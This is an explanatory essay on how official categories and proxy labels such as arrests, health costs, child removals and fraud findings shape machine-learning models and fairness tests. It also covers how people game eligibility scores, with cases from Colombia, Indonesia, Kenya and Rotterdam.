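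In both life2vec and Delphi-2M, diagnoses from the same ICD chapter end up with similar embeddings, although neither model was given the chapters. Some of this grouping surely reflects the body, since complications of pregnancy naturally occur together. But specialist clinics may also mostly enter codes from their own chapters, which would produce the same pattern, and Shmatko and colleagues traced some of the grouping to the source of the records. The grouping therefore can't by itself confirm that the ICD divides up disease correctly. French wage statistics had a similar circularity, in which statisticians rediscovered the job categories that negotiators had written into pay agreements. In life2vec, however, the code for heart implants sits among the heart diseases, though the ICD files it in a different chapter, so the model was not just reproducing the official arrangement.

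Developers have since built larger models and tried other encodings. *TWICE* (2026), a paper on forecasting for intensive-care patients, reviews several of these, including CoMET, which was trained on data from 118 million patients in 310 American health systems. The *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) generates whole careers from administrative data, including when each event happens and how long it lasts. *LifeSentence* (2026) replaces the codes with ordinary sentences and gives them to a language model already trained on text. Using data on about 65,000 people, it outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks. A sentence about a barber lets the model use what it has already learned about barbers, which the bare code 5141 can't do, but the model still can't supply facts about a particular barber that nobody recorded.

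*Births are difficult to predict*, published by Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues in September 2026, made it clearer how much such missing facts matter. They had organised a contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained models on about 4 million people from registers covering the full population, while others used a survey with fewer than 1,400 people. Entries were scored on F1, which combines the share of people predicted to have a child who did so with the share of people who had a child that the model found. A perfect model scores 1. The best register model scored 0.59. It found 64 per cent of the people who had a child, and 55 per cent of those it picked out had one. An adapted life2vec and an adapted language model both scored 0.57, slightly below an established method that combines many decision trees.

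The best survey model scored 0.76, but births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier. After the organisers corrected for this, the score fell to 0.63, too close to the register model's 0.59 to show a clear difference. When they ran both models on the same people, however, the survey model had the smaller error. A single survey question, on whether and when people intended to have children, scored 0.64 by itself on the uncorrected sample, and the two survey models the organisers retrained without it did much worse. The Dutch registers do not record these intentions because no government office needs to know them. Adding more people to the register data would not make up for this, since the register model gained little beyond 100,000 people. Chance also limits how well any model can predict births. Using what is known about conception and miscarriage, Sivak and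 colleagues estimated that even an ideal model of the register population would score only 0.88 to 0.96.

### Why a team in Brazil borrowed a vocabulary

*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) shows why developers often don't draw up categories to suit their own task, though in principle they could. It examines Brazil's national participation platform, which holds more than 60,000 proposals from citizens. A publicly funded team wanted to sort the proposals by theme so that officials could answer them, and the study followed this work for 15 months through project files and six interviews. The lead researcher was an engineer on the team, which gave the study unusual access but also meant that the interviewer had shared in the decisions being discussed.

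The team began with software that groups similar texts without a fixed list of themes. Managers would have had to interpret the resulting groups, and the team had no agreed answers to check them against. A list of categories then passed among the government body that had requested the platform, the developers and the moderators. When the list seemed almost finished, it was rejected as not what the business side wanted. Someone (it is unclear from the interviews who) then suggested the VCGE, a subject vocabulary that the federal administration already used.

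People gave different reasons for accepting the official categories. The categories were available, covered every agency and used terms managers knew, and the team could point to them if anyone asked where the themes came from. They also gave the developers labels, so they could train a classifier to predict the official category and calculate a score. Hardly anyone argued that the categories suited the proposals. The director of the requesting body called them "the language of the administration, not the language of the citizen". For simplicity, the team allowed at most two themes per proposal, although one member said a proposal could belong to three or four.

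After that, the scores measured agreement with the borrowed vocabulary. Reorganising the classes raised the scores, but Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that the new classes were more useful to officials, and nobody reported checking the categories with citizens. This is only one project, and its classifier may never have gone into full use. Still, the reasons its members gave are ordinary, and none depended on the categories fitting what people had written.

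### Racial categories in fairness tests

Official categories also determine which groups researchers compare when they test whether a model is fair. A common test, equality of opportunity, requires that among people who really have the outcome Y = 1, the model is equally likely to predict it in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Here Ŷ is the prediction and A is the recorded group. The formula takes A as given, though in practice A comes from a form that somebody filled in.

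The best-known dispute in the field concerns COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The data on race came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. For *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues asked one of the ProPublica journalists how the office had assigned race to defendants, and he did not know. The office treated "Hispanic" as a race, which the census does not. A sociologist also told the researchers that one person's recorded race can change between files within a single jurisdiction.

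Errors in recording defendants' groups can change a test result. Suppose a model wrongly flags 40 per cent of the harmless defendants in one group and 20 per cent in another of the same size. If clerks record a random tenth of each group in the other group, the recorded rates will be 38 and 22 per cent, and the measured gap will be 16 points instead of 20. If the clerks' mistakes depend on something that also affects the score, such as a previous arrest, the measured gap could be larger or smaller than the real one.

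Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, argue that racial categories in the United States developed as a ranking, which segregation in housing, schools and work keeps in place. In their view, developers who ignore race will build systems that reproduce the resulting inequality, while those who use racial data treat a political ranking as a fixed property of individuals and so help to preserve it. At a minimum, Benthall and Haynes want every racial label in a dataset to come with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances.

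They also propose avoiding the dilemma by inferring the groups from segregation itself. Each person j has a list of features xⱼ that bear on appearance, class and ancestry. Adding up the lists of everyone in neighbourhood i gives a total Xᵢ, and the totals are scaled to make them comparable. Principal component analysis, a standard method, then finds the weighted combination of features, w, along which the neighbourhoods differ most. Each person is scored as w · xⱼ, and the population is split at some threshold. The two resulting groups replace A in the fairness test. A similar procedure works on social networks, with pairs of connected people instead of neighbourhoods.

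Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested this method. The main risk, which they acknowledge, is that a town's neighbourhoods may differ most by income, in which case the method will separate rich from poor. They suggest checking the inferred groups against recorded race, which brings back the labels the method was supposed to avoid. If the groups did not match any known race, Benthall and Haynes would count that as a possible discovery of unrecognised discrimination. But a mismatch could equally mean that the method had failed, and the neighbourhood data alone would not be enough to tell which.

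Hanna and colleagues accept the criticism of racial categories but oppose replacing them with inferred groups. Even if race is a social construction, they argue, people sort each other by it, and a race-like substitute avoids measuring that. Groups inferred from housing may also mean little in a test of courts or schools. And people will interpret the new groups as races whatever researchers call them, much as customers of genetic ancestry tests do with their results. Hanna and colleagues would rather have researchers treat race as having several dimensions and justify the measure they choose for each setting. This seems better where the concern is discrimination by people who see race, since a landlord who turns someone away because of race is not responding to a statistically inferred group. Inferred groups might still be useful as an additional check.

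Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, measured how consistent racial labels are across datasets. They took four collections of face photographs that researchers use to test for bias, all with the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. Annotators usually assign such labels by looking at the face. Khan and Fu trained a separate classifier on each collection to learn how it assigned race, then gave all the classifiers the same faces. The classifiers agreed strongly about some people and disagreed about others. Among people annotators had labelled White, the classifiers were most likely to agree about those who were blond. Some ethnic groups fell outside the category whose name would seem to include them. A company that removes a bias against "South Asian" faces on one collection may therefore find it again on another.

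More detailed categories would address some of these complaints, but they leave fewer people in each group. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) reports a fairness test of a model that predicted risk from COVID-19. The patients had given 8 different answers about race and 48 about ethnicity, making up to 384 possible combined groups. The sample was too small even to combine race with a simple split between Hispanic and non-Hispanic.

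### Occupations as a measure of what AI can do

Researchers who want to know how much paid work AI systems can do need a list of what that work involves. Many use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations through nearly 20,000 short task statements.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used O*NET to build *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of how models perform on professional work. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US output, and looked in each sector for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages. They used a language model to label every O*NET task as digital or not, and counted an occupation as predominantly digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. This gave them 44 occupations. Experienced professionals then wrote 1,320 tasks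 based on their own work and matched them to O*NET statements.

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks is eligible if six of them happen on a computer, but the test leaves out the other four. If only five do, the whole occupation is excluded. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the test also omits manual work, communication between people, and tasks that need tacit knowledge, personal data or a firm's own software. Each test task comes with full instructions, whereas workers often have to find out what the task is. A high score for an occupation is therefore evidence about the part of the job that can be handed over as a file. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 further tasks that extend coverage to 80 occupation codes and usually take longer, but these too follow O*NET's list of occupations.

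Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the same database to track what people do with AI. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first paper of its Economic Index, used software to match a million conversations with Claude to the closest O*NET task. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2 per cent of the conversations. In about 36 per cent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the listed tasks.

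A match does not reveal the user's job. Handa and colleagues point out that a question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone who wants to lose weight. The fixed list also has no entry for work that AI has newly created, although they think their software could detect such work separately. The share of tasks depends on how the Department of Labor divided each job. If an occupation has eight tasks and people use Claude for two, it reaches the 25 per cent mark. If officials had written those two as one statement, the same use would cover one task in seven, or 14 per cent.

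O*NET remains attractive for much the same reasons as Brazil's vocabulary. It exists, covers every sector, and connects to other official figures. Patwardhan and colleagues could put a dollar value on each task because the government publishes median wages for matching occupations.

### Simulated people

Some companies now sell simulated survey respondents, which cost less than real ones. A client describes a person by categories such as sex, age or political outlook, and a model supplies the answers. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tests one commercial model, Jev, on 20 two-option questions from American surveys held between 2017 and 2021. Wu and Xiao asked Jev how likely a randomly chosen respondent was to have given each answer, and compared its probabilities with the real answers.

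Some of the model's estimates for the whole population were close, while others were off by as much as 23.5 percentage points. One question was whether men and women have similar abilities at work. In the survey, 63.3 per cent said they did, and the model estimated 61.3 per cent. Wu and Xiao then told the model the respondent's sex and that the respondent claimed traditional values. It predicted that 16 per cent of such men would see the sexes as similar, when 56 per cent actually had, and 19.7 per cent of such women, when 62.4 per cent had. The accurate overall estimate did not reveal these errors. Coarse codes hide differences between people, but here a category greatly exaggerated how much people differed from the rest of the population.

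Extra information did not always do harm. When the model received a person's real answer to a related question, such as whether they had a savings account, its predictions improved in several comparisons. Building a complete artificial respondent is harder, because each invented answer feeds into the next. The share of people with both credit-card debt and a car loan should come out the same whichever question the model answers first:

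P(debt) × P(loan | debt) = P(loan) × P(debt | loan)

If a model estimates that half of people have card debt and that 40 per cent of those have a car loan, its answers imply that 20 per cent have both. If reversing the order of the questions produces estimates that 40 per cent have a car loan and that 60 per cent of those have card debt, the implied figure is 24 per cent. No real population could match both sets of answers. Wu and Xiao reversed the order in two sets of three questions, and in both the model produced a different population. They tested one version of one model on selected questions, so the errors may differ in size for other models or questions. Repeating the order check doesn't require survey data, but finding out which order is more accurate requires answers to both questions from the same real people.

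## When the model is trained to predict an official's decision

In the 1980s, a British medical school had far more applicants than places, so it developed a computer program to help sort them. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, reports that the school trained the program on its admission files from earlier years. The labels were past selectors' yes-or-no decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the selectors had done so. Its prediction error could not have revealed this, because a program that copied the selectors exactly would have had an error of zero.

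### Missed cases and false recordings

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) begins its remedy by separating the condition people care about from the measurement that stands in for it. Nobody can directly observe a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care, so researchers infer them from test scores or medical bills. They ought to state and test the assumptions behind each inference. COMPAS, the program that scores defendants, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. An arrest is a proxy label, one that stands in for a condition nobody recorded directly. It misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people.

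Suppose a share p of a group has the condition. Officials record a share d of these true cases, and wrongly record a share f of everyone else. The recorded rate is

r = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Two groups of 1,000 benefit claimants might each include 100 people who have committed fraud. If investigators catch 60 of them in the first group and 30 in the second, perhaps because they visit the first group's neighbourhood more often, and never accuse anyone wrongly, the files will show fraud rates of 6 per cent and 3 per cent. A model that minimises its error on these files will estimate that people in the first group are twice as likely to have committed fraud. It will look well calibrated and do just as well on new files from the same office, even though the whole difference comes from detection. Deleting the group from the features won't help much if a postcode reveals it.

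False records matter most when a condition is rare, because far more people can be wrongly recorded as having it. If investigators also record fraud for 2 per cent of the 900 honest people in the first group, they add 18 false cases to the 60 real ones, so nearly a quarter of the people labelled as fraudulent are innocent.

The same formula, rewritten as r = f + p × (d − f), also shows when a proxy does little harm. If d and f are the same for everyone, and officials are more likely to record a true case than a false one, the recorded rate rises with the true rate. A model can then rank people in the right order even if officials miss most cases. Unequal detection spoils the ranking, and it cannot be identified from the files alone. A recorded rate of 6 per cent could mean a true rate of 10 per cent with 60 per cent detection, or a true rate of 20 per cent with 30 per cent detection.

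Comparing the model with a second measure may not help either. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, COMPAS scores would probably correlate with the scores of any other model that uses arrests, and this agreement would hide the problem both models share.

### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

American health systems use commercial models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the model predicted which patients would cost the most. A patient's total cost reflects many decisions, not a single official's, about whom to refer, test and treat. It also reflects whether the patient could get to a doctor.

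*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* compares Black and White patients to whom the model gave the same risk score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Less money is spent on Black patients' care because they have worse access to it, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to have the same predicted cost. According to the paper, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

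A model can predict costs very well and still produce this result. Suppose two women have the same four chronic illnesses, but care costs $12,000 a year for one and $7,000 for the other, who lives far from a clinic. A model that predicts cost should rank the first woman higher. If the developers used the same features and method to predict the number of chronic illnesses instead, the women's equal counts would give no grounds for ranking her higher. The count would still be a proxy, since someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, but it would remove one large source of the difference, the amount of treatment each woman received for the same diagnoses.

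### Removing children in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. State law requires an investigation if a report alleges abuse or severe neglect. Since August 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given the screeners a score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the model estimates the probability of safety problems serious enough that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the default is to investigate, though supervisors regularly override it.

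The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped this label because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. A letter in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) explained that if someone mistakes a family's poverty for neglect and the family is still poor a year later, someone may well make the same mistake again. The letter quoted Virginia Eubanks, who argues in *Automating Inequality* that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting".

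Removal is far more serious than a second phone call, but it depends on more officials. Someone has to report the family, a screener has to choose an investigation, an investigator has to conclude that the child is in danger, and a judge has to agree. Together, these decisions determine d in the formula, the chance that a child in real danger gets the label. Removals of children who were safe count toward f.

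The American Civil Liberties Union's audit *The Devil is in the Details* objects that the tool predicts a future agency action that it also helps to bring about, which makes it hard to say what an accurate prediction or an error would be. The audit also criticises how the county labels households based on children's scores. In its hypothetical example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest, but the county classifies the household as high-risk because of the eldest's score. Under this policy, 33 per cent of Black households in the audit's data were classified as high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households.

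The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) answers the main objection. A judge decides on removal, and lawyers represent the parents, the children and the county, so the county considers the outcome "reasonably independent" of its child-welfare system. Investigators also never see the score. These are real safeguards, but they apply late in the process, because the judge sees only families the agency has investigated, and the score influences which families it investigates.

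The developers also compared the scores with hospital records. Among children with the highest score, 0.65 per cent had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 per cent of those with the lowest. Hospital records are better evidence than another child-welfare record would be, and they suggest the model detects real danger as well as the agency's habits. The comparison does not show that a given score means the same danger for every group. More than 99 in 100 children with the highest score had no such visit.

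The county has changed its public description of the score. An older version of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page described a prediction of "future involvement in child welfare". The department's current page describes the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years" and does not mention removal. A screener or parent who reads only the newer description could easily mistake a prediction of removal for a prediction of harm.

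*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced and found that it narrowed racial gaps, which critics had feared it would widen. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about White children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, so some caution is warranted, but these results are counts of decisions and hold whether or not removal is a good label. The paper also reports that wrong decisions in both directions became less common for both groups. That finding depends much more on the label, because the researchers used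 later removals to judge which decisions had been wrong.

### A trial with an outside measure

A randomised trial in Colorado comes closer to testing whether such a score protects children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) examines a similar tool from the same group of developers, in a county that Allegheny's 2024 review identifies as Larimer. The model was built to predict removal within two years, partly because removal was one of the firmer signs of severe concern in the agency's data. It relied mainly on a family's past contact with child welfare and could not use the current allegation.

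Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, in a trial covering 4,681 children, the researchers randomly assigned households to have a score available or not. Households that were reported again kept their assignment. When a score was available, teams wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of cases, but they did not have to follow it.

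Grimon and Mills took their main outcome from statewide hospital records, which neither the model nor the social workers had produced. They combined six kinds of visit, including injuries and avoidable emergencies, into an index of harm. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from an average of 0.17 to about 0.13 per child, though this result on its own was not significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.068). The January 2025 version of the paper had reported a 29 per cent fall in injuries, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

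The trial supports giving experienced teams a summary of the records. It gives much less support to investigating whoever scores highest, and it does not show that removal was a good label. Teams with the tool did not investigate more children overall, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than they would have without it. They seem to have chosen better among families by other means. Their notes suggest that the score saved them effort in piecing together a family's history, and that they paid more attention to what had changed since. The researchers' simulations also suggest that teams with the tool did better than the score alone would have.

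The trial also found that teams with the score investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, without a detectable rise in harm. But the trial included only 170 Black children, too few for a firm conclusion.

Social workers elsewhere also seem to treat such scores as limited evidence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high or low scores but ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the model gave too much weight to history and had too little information about the family's situation. They rarely changed their decisions to match the score.

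### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and it investigated the top 1,000 each year on average. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while investigators visited others at home, where they looked through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which published *Methodology*, obtained the model from the city, along with training data that officials had disclosed by accident.

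The labels, "yes fraud" and "no fraud", came from the city's past investigations. Fraud included unintentional breaches of the rules, so a person who forgot to report a change in income could have the same label as one who had hidden a job. The city had chosen some of the people it investigated at random. It had chosen others because of anonymous tips, because they belonged to a group under special scrutiny, such as young men in one neighbourhood, or because an earlier version of the model had flagged them.

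This mixture can make one group appear to commit more fraud than another when both commit it equally often. Suppose investigators find fraud in 60 per cent of cases that begin with a tip and 30 per cent of cases from group investigations, for both women and men. If 80 per cent of the women in the files came from tips but only 20 per cent of the men did, 54 per cent of the women and 36 per cent of the men will have a fraud label. A model trained on these files would associate being a woman with fraud. Lighthouse Reports could not determine which groups this had affected in Rotterdam, but the files were plainly unlike the city's welfare population. About half the people in them had a fraud label, compared with around 21 per cent in a random sample. A representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880 people under 27, but this one had 52. Yet age influenced the score more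 than any other feature, with younger people scoring higher.

The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, languages, neighbourhood and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. To measure the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone in one to "woman" and everyone in the other to "man", and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be classed as high-risk. When the journalists changed all the language features together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be classed as high-risk as people with good Dutch. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had already warned that using fluency in Dutch as an input could lead to unwanted discrimination.

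These tests show what raised a score, but not whether the higher scores were mistaken. The city withheld the individual fraud labels, so the journalists could not compare error rates between groups. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better than random selection. If random checks find a breach in 21 of every 100 cases, the model would find one in about 31, so roughly two in three of the people it flagged would have broken no rule. Rotterdam changed the features four times, then suspended the model in 2021. The city accepted the journalists' overall findings of bias and said that no such model could be completely free of bias.

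A machine-learning model also helped select parents for investigation in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. The scandal, which came to light in 2019, revealed a damaging campaign against families who received the benefit. The Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the model for using features such as whether a parent was a Dutch national, and the government abandoned it after the scandal. But the model was only one of several ways of choosing parents, and Lighthouse Reports says the extent of its role remains unclear, so it would be a mistake to blame the whole affair on the model or its labels.

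### Which German job-seekers are at risk

Labelling someone long-term unemployed still involves discretion, though it seems a firmer label than fraud because an office only has to count days. *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023) examines how much discretion remains, using German labour-market records. German law sets the threshold at more than a year of continuous unemployment. Someone on a training course for the unemployed still counts as unemployed, and an illness of up to six weeks does not restart the count. A spell of unemployment can end when the person finds work or when they stop contacting the employment office. Someone who stops after ten months without a job therefore does not count as long-term unemployed. Ireland's employment service uses a model that predicts whether people move into work, and under that label the same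 person would not count as a success.

The measured rate of long-term unemployment depends on whether the office counts spells or people. In the German data, 15.2 per cent of unemployment spells became long-term, but 26.1 per cent of the people who were ever unemployed had at least one long-term spell.

The researchers trained models by four standard methods on unemployment spells from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on 89,710 spells from 2016. They assumed that the employment office would offer extra support to either the 10 per cent or the 25 per cent with the highest predicted risk. At the 10 per cent cut-off, the best model flagged 29 per cent of the spells that became long-term, and 37.2 per cent of the spells it flagged became long-term. At the 25 per cent cut-off, it flagged 57.7 per cent of the spells that became long-term, but only 29.6 per cent of the spells it flagged became long-term.

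Models with similar accuracy often flagged different people. At the 10 per cent cut-off, each model flagged 8,971 spells. The two most similar models, which both combined many decision trees, shared 65.1 per cent of the spells that either flagged, so each flagged about 1,900 that the other did not. For an ordinary logistic regression and a version that penalises large coefficients, the number was about 2,650. The ordinary regression was somewhat less accurate than the rest, and at this cut-off it favoured older job-seekers. An employment office's choice of method could therefore change who gets help, and could give older people priority without anyone having decided to. Leaving out gender and nationality, which an office might do to be fair, hardly affected accuracy.

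### When another label would be better

Sometimes the office already has records that measure the condition more directly. A hospital that wants to find sick patients can use test results and diagnoses, which have gaps but don't make a patient look sicker just because their care is expensive. A welfare office can improve its fraud labels by investigating people at random, so that suspicion no longer determines who appears in the training data. Investigators may still miss some kinds of fraud, and random investigations cost money. They also raise a moral problem, because at Rotterdam's rate of 21 per cent, 79 of every 100 people in a random sample would be investigated although they had broken no rule.

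For child abuse, the most direct label may be too rare to train on. The Colorado trial's control group had about 12 hospital visits with an explicit maltreatment code per 1,000 children, and doctors are known to miss many cases. Grimon and Mills added more common kinds of visit to get a usable measure, but these included accidents unrelated to abuse. Their index is still useful for checking a model that predicts removals, because different people produced the hospital and removal records. For crime, Jacobs and Wallach think that no system can fully capture what people have done by using arrests. A developer who trains a model on arrests can describe it as predicting arrests, and the court can decide whether that prediction is useful.

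Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed condition from disputes about what the condition is. They regard the second kind as disputes about values, which people should debate openly instead of leaving them implicit in the mathematics. The health model raised both kinds. One was whether spending measures illness, a largely factual question to which the answer was no. The other was whether a programme should take the sickest patients or those it can help most, which is a question of values.

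An employment office faces the same choice. Suppose one job-seeker has an 80 per cent risk of long-term unemployment, which a training course would lower to 75 per cent. Another has a 40 per cent risk, which the course would lower to 20 per cent. The first gets the last place on the course if the office gives priority to the person at highest risk, but the second gets it if the office wants to prevent as much long-term unemployment as possible. Better records could make all four percentages more accurate, but the office would still have to decide whom it most wants to help.

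## How people respond to being classified

Job-seekers, benefit claimants and parents supply many of the answers that officials record, and they often know that one answer brings money and another brings trouble. They can change how they describe themselves, change how they live, or avoid the office. Researchers have found some evidence of each response but can rarely tell them apart from the records. For example, a family is recorded as having no television whether it sold the set or hid it.

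### Bunching below the line in Colombia

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities sent interviewers door to door in poorer neighbourhoods for a Census of the Poor. A computer program turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, schooling and household members into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns, people with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits.

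In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. In the early years, they found no clear jump in the number of people at the eligibility cutoff. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the scoring formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, there were far more people just below the cutoff than just above it, and the difference grew over the following years.

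Economists call such a pile-up at a threshold "bunching". Suppose 1,000 families would normally score 46 or 47 and another 1,000 would score 48 or 49. If the files show 1,400 and 600, someone has probably moved about 400 families across the threshold. The totals don't show which families were moved or who moved them.

Colombia's 1999 recession could have lowered many scores, but it would not explain a jump at the cutoff of 47. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain by lying. Those scores showed no such jump.

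Most of the evidence suggests that officials, rather than poor families, manipulated the test. A family could lower its score by hiding its television, but it could not aim for a score of 47 without knowing the formula. In one municipality, the files recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 per cent scored below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

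The timing also suggests that politicians were involved. In the six months before a mayoral election, bunching was greater in municipalities where the previous race had been close. A one standard deviation increase in competitiveness was associated with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in the size of the jump. At other times, the closeness of the race made no detectable difference. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified.

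Some respondents surely lied too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid their belongings or borrowed children, and cite research that documents manipulation by individuals in the second census, which began in 2003. But the bunching is poor evidence of how ordinary people respond to classification.

It is much better evidence of what can go wrong with training data. In most cases the recorded score matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate a lower score. A developer who checked the files for consistency would find little wrong and would then train a model on false answers.

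### Owning a television and admitting to it

In Indonesia, researchers could distinguish changes in what people owned from changes in what they reported owning. Most households there pay no tax, so the government has no record of their income and uses a proxy-means test to predict it from their housing and possessions. Households can see which possessions the interviewer asks about, but the government keeps the formula secret.

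In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) worked with the government to vary two questions in its 2015 targeting census of 25 million households. They randomly assigned the questions across the country's 34 provinces. For the first question, interviewers asked either whether a household had a flat-screen television or how many rooms it had, depending on the province. The second question was about either SIM cards or toilets.

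About six months later, a separate national survey asked some 291,000 households about all four. In provinces where the census had included the television question, households were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning a flat-screen television. On average, 11 per cent of households reported owning one, so this was a fall of about 15 per cent. The other three questions had no detectable effect, and the television effect had disappeared a year later.

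Banerjee and colleagues then obtained sales figures from a market-research firm that covered 85 to 90 per cent of the market for large flat-screen televisions. Sales would have had to fall by 61 per cent to reduce the number of televisions in people's homes by 15 per cent in so short a time, but they did not fall. Banerjee and colleagues attribute at least 96 per cent of the drop to what people told interviewers.

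People seem to have chosen sensibly which item to lie about. The researchers estimate that many owners could have raised their chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points by denying that they had a television, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. A television is also easy to hide under a cloth, whereas interviewers usually walk through the house and can see the rooms and the toilet.

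The experiment's main weakness is that it randomised only 34 provinces, and the firm supplied sales figures for just four groups of them. It also added only a couple of questions to a long list, and a simpler rule might change what people do. When England and Scotland taxed houses by their windows, owners boarded up windows. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that governments may favour complicated secret formulas partly because people change their behaviour less in response to them.

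Even a small lie can affect other people, though, because governments usually derive these formulas from household surveys. Suppose 100 families with a television earn $300 a month and 100 without one earn $100. If 15 of the owners deny having a television, the survey will show 115 families without one, with an average income of $126. A formula fitted to these answers would predict $126 for every family that reports no television. The families that told the truth would look about a quarter richer than they are, so some could lose a benefit.

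Kenya now uses a similar test to decide what people pay for health cover. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), a machine-learning model predicts people's incomes from dozens of questions about how they live and what they own. Many Kenyans expressed shock and anger on social media at the amounts. People have a reason to understate what they own, but this reaction isn't evidence that they do.

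### Guessing what a model rewards

A field experiment in Nairobi tested how people respond to a model when they know its formula and when they have to guess. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, had 1,557 people install an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as when they called or texted, but not what they said. It imitated the apps of Kenyan lenders, who use such data to decide how much to lend.

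In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour. In others, the researchers paid randomly chosen people for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text they sent. People responded most when the behaviour was easy to change. Each US cent offered per text led them to send about 25 more texts a week, while each cent offered per person called during working hours led them to call only about 0.5 more people.

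Björkegren and colleagues used these responses to estimate a cost, c, for changing each behaviour. If a rule pays b cents per action, a typical person should change that behaviour by about b/c. A standard method for identifying high earners produced a rule that added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The estimated costs were 0.591 for calls and 0.035 for texts, so someone who wanted to look rich should make about one more call (0.625/0.591) and send about 11 fewer texts (0.395/0.035). The researchers' alternative rule allowed for this by cutting the penalty on outgoing texts to 0.107 cents, while keeping the reward for calls almost as high.

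Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if the app guessed that they were high earners. Some saw the rule the app used and could calculate what each change would earn. Others learned only what the app was trying to guess. The group that did not see the rule made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, both changes in the wrong direction. The group that saw it made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. But behaviour varied so much from week to week that none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero.

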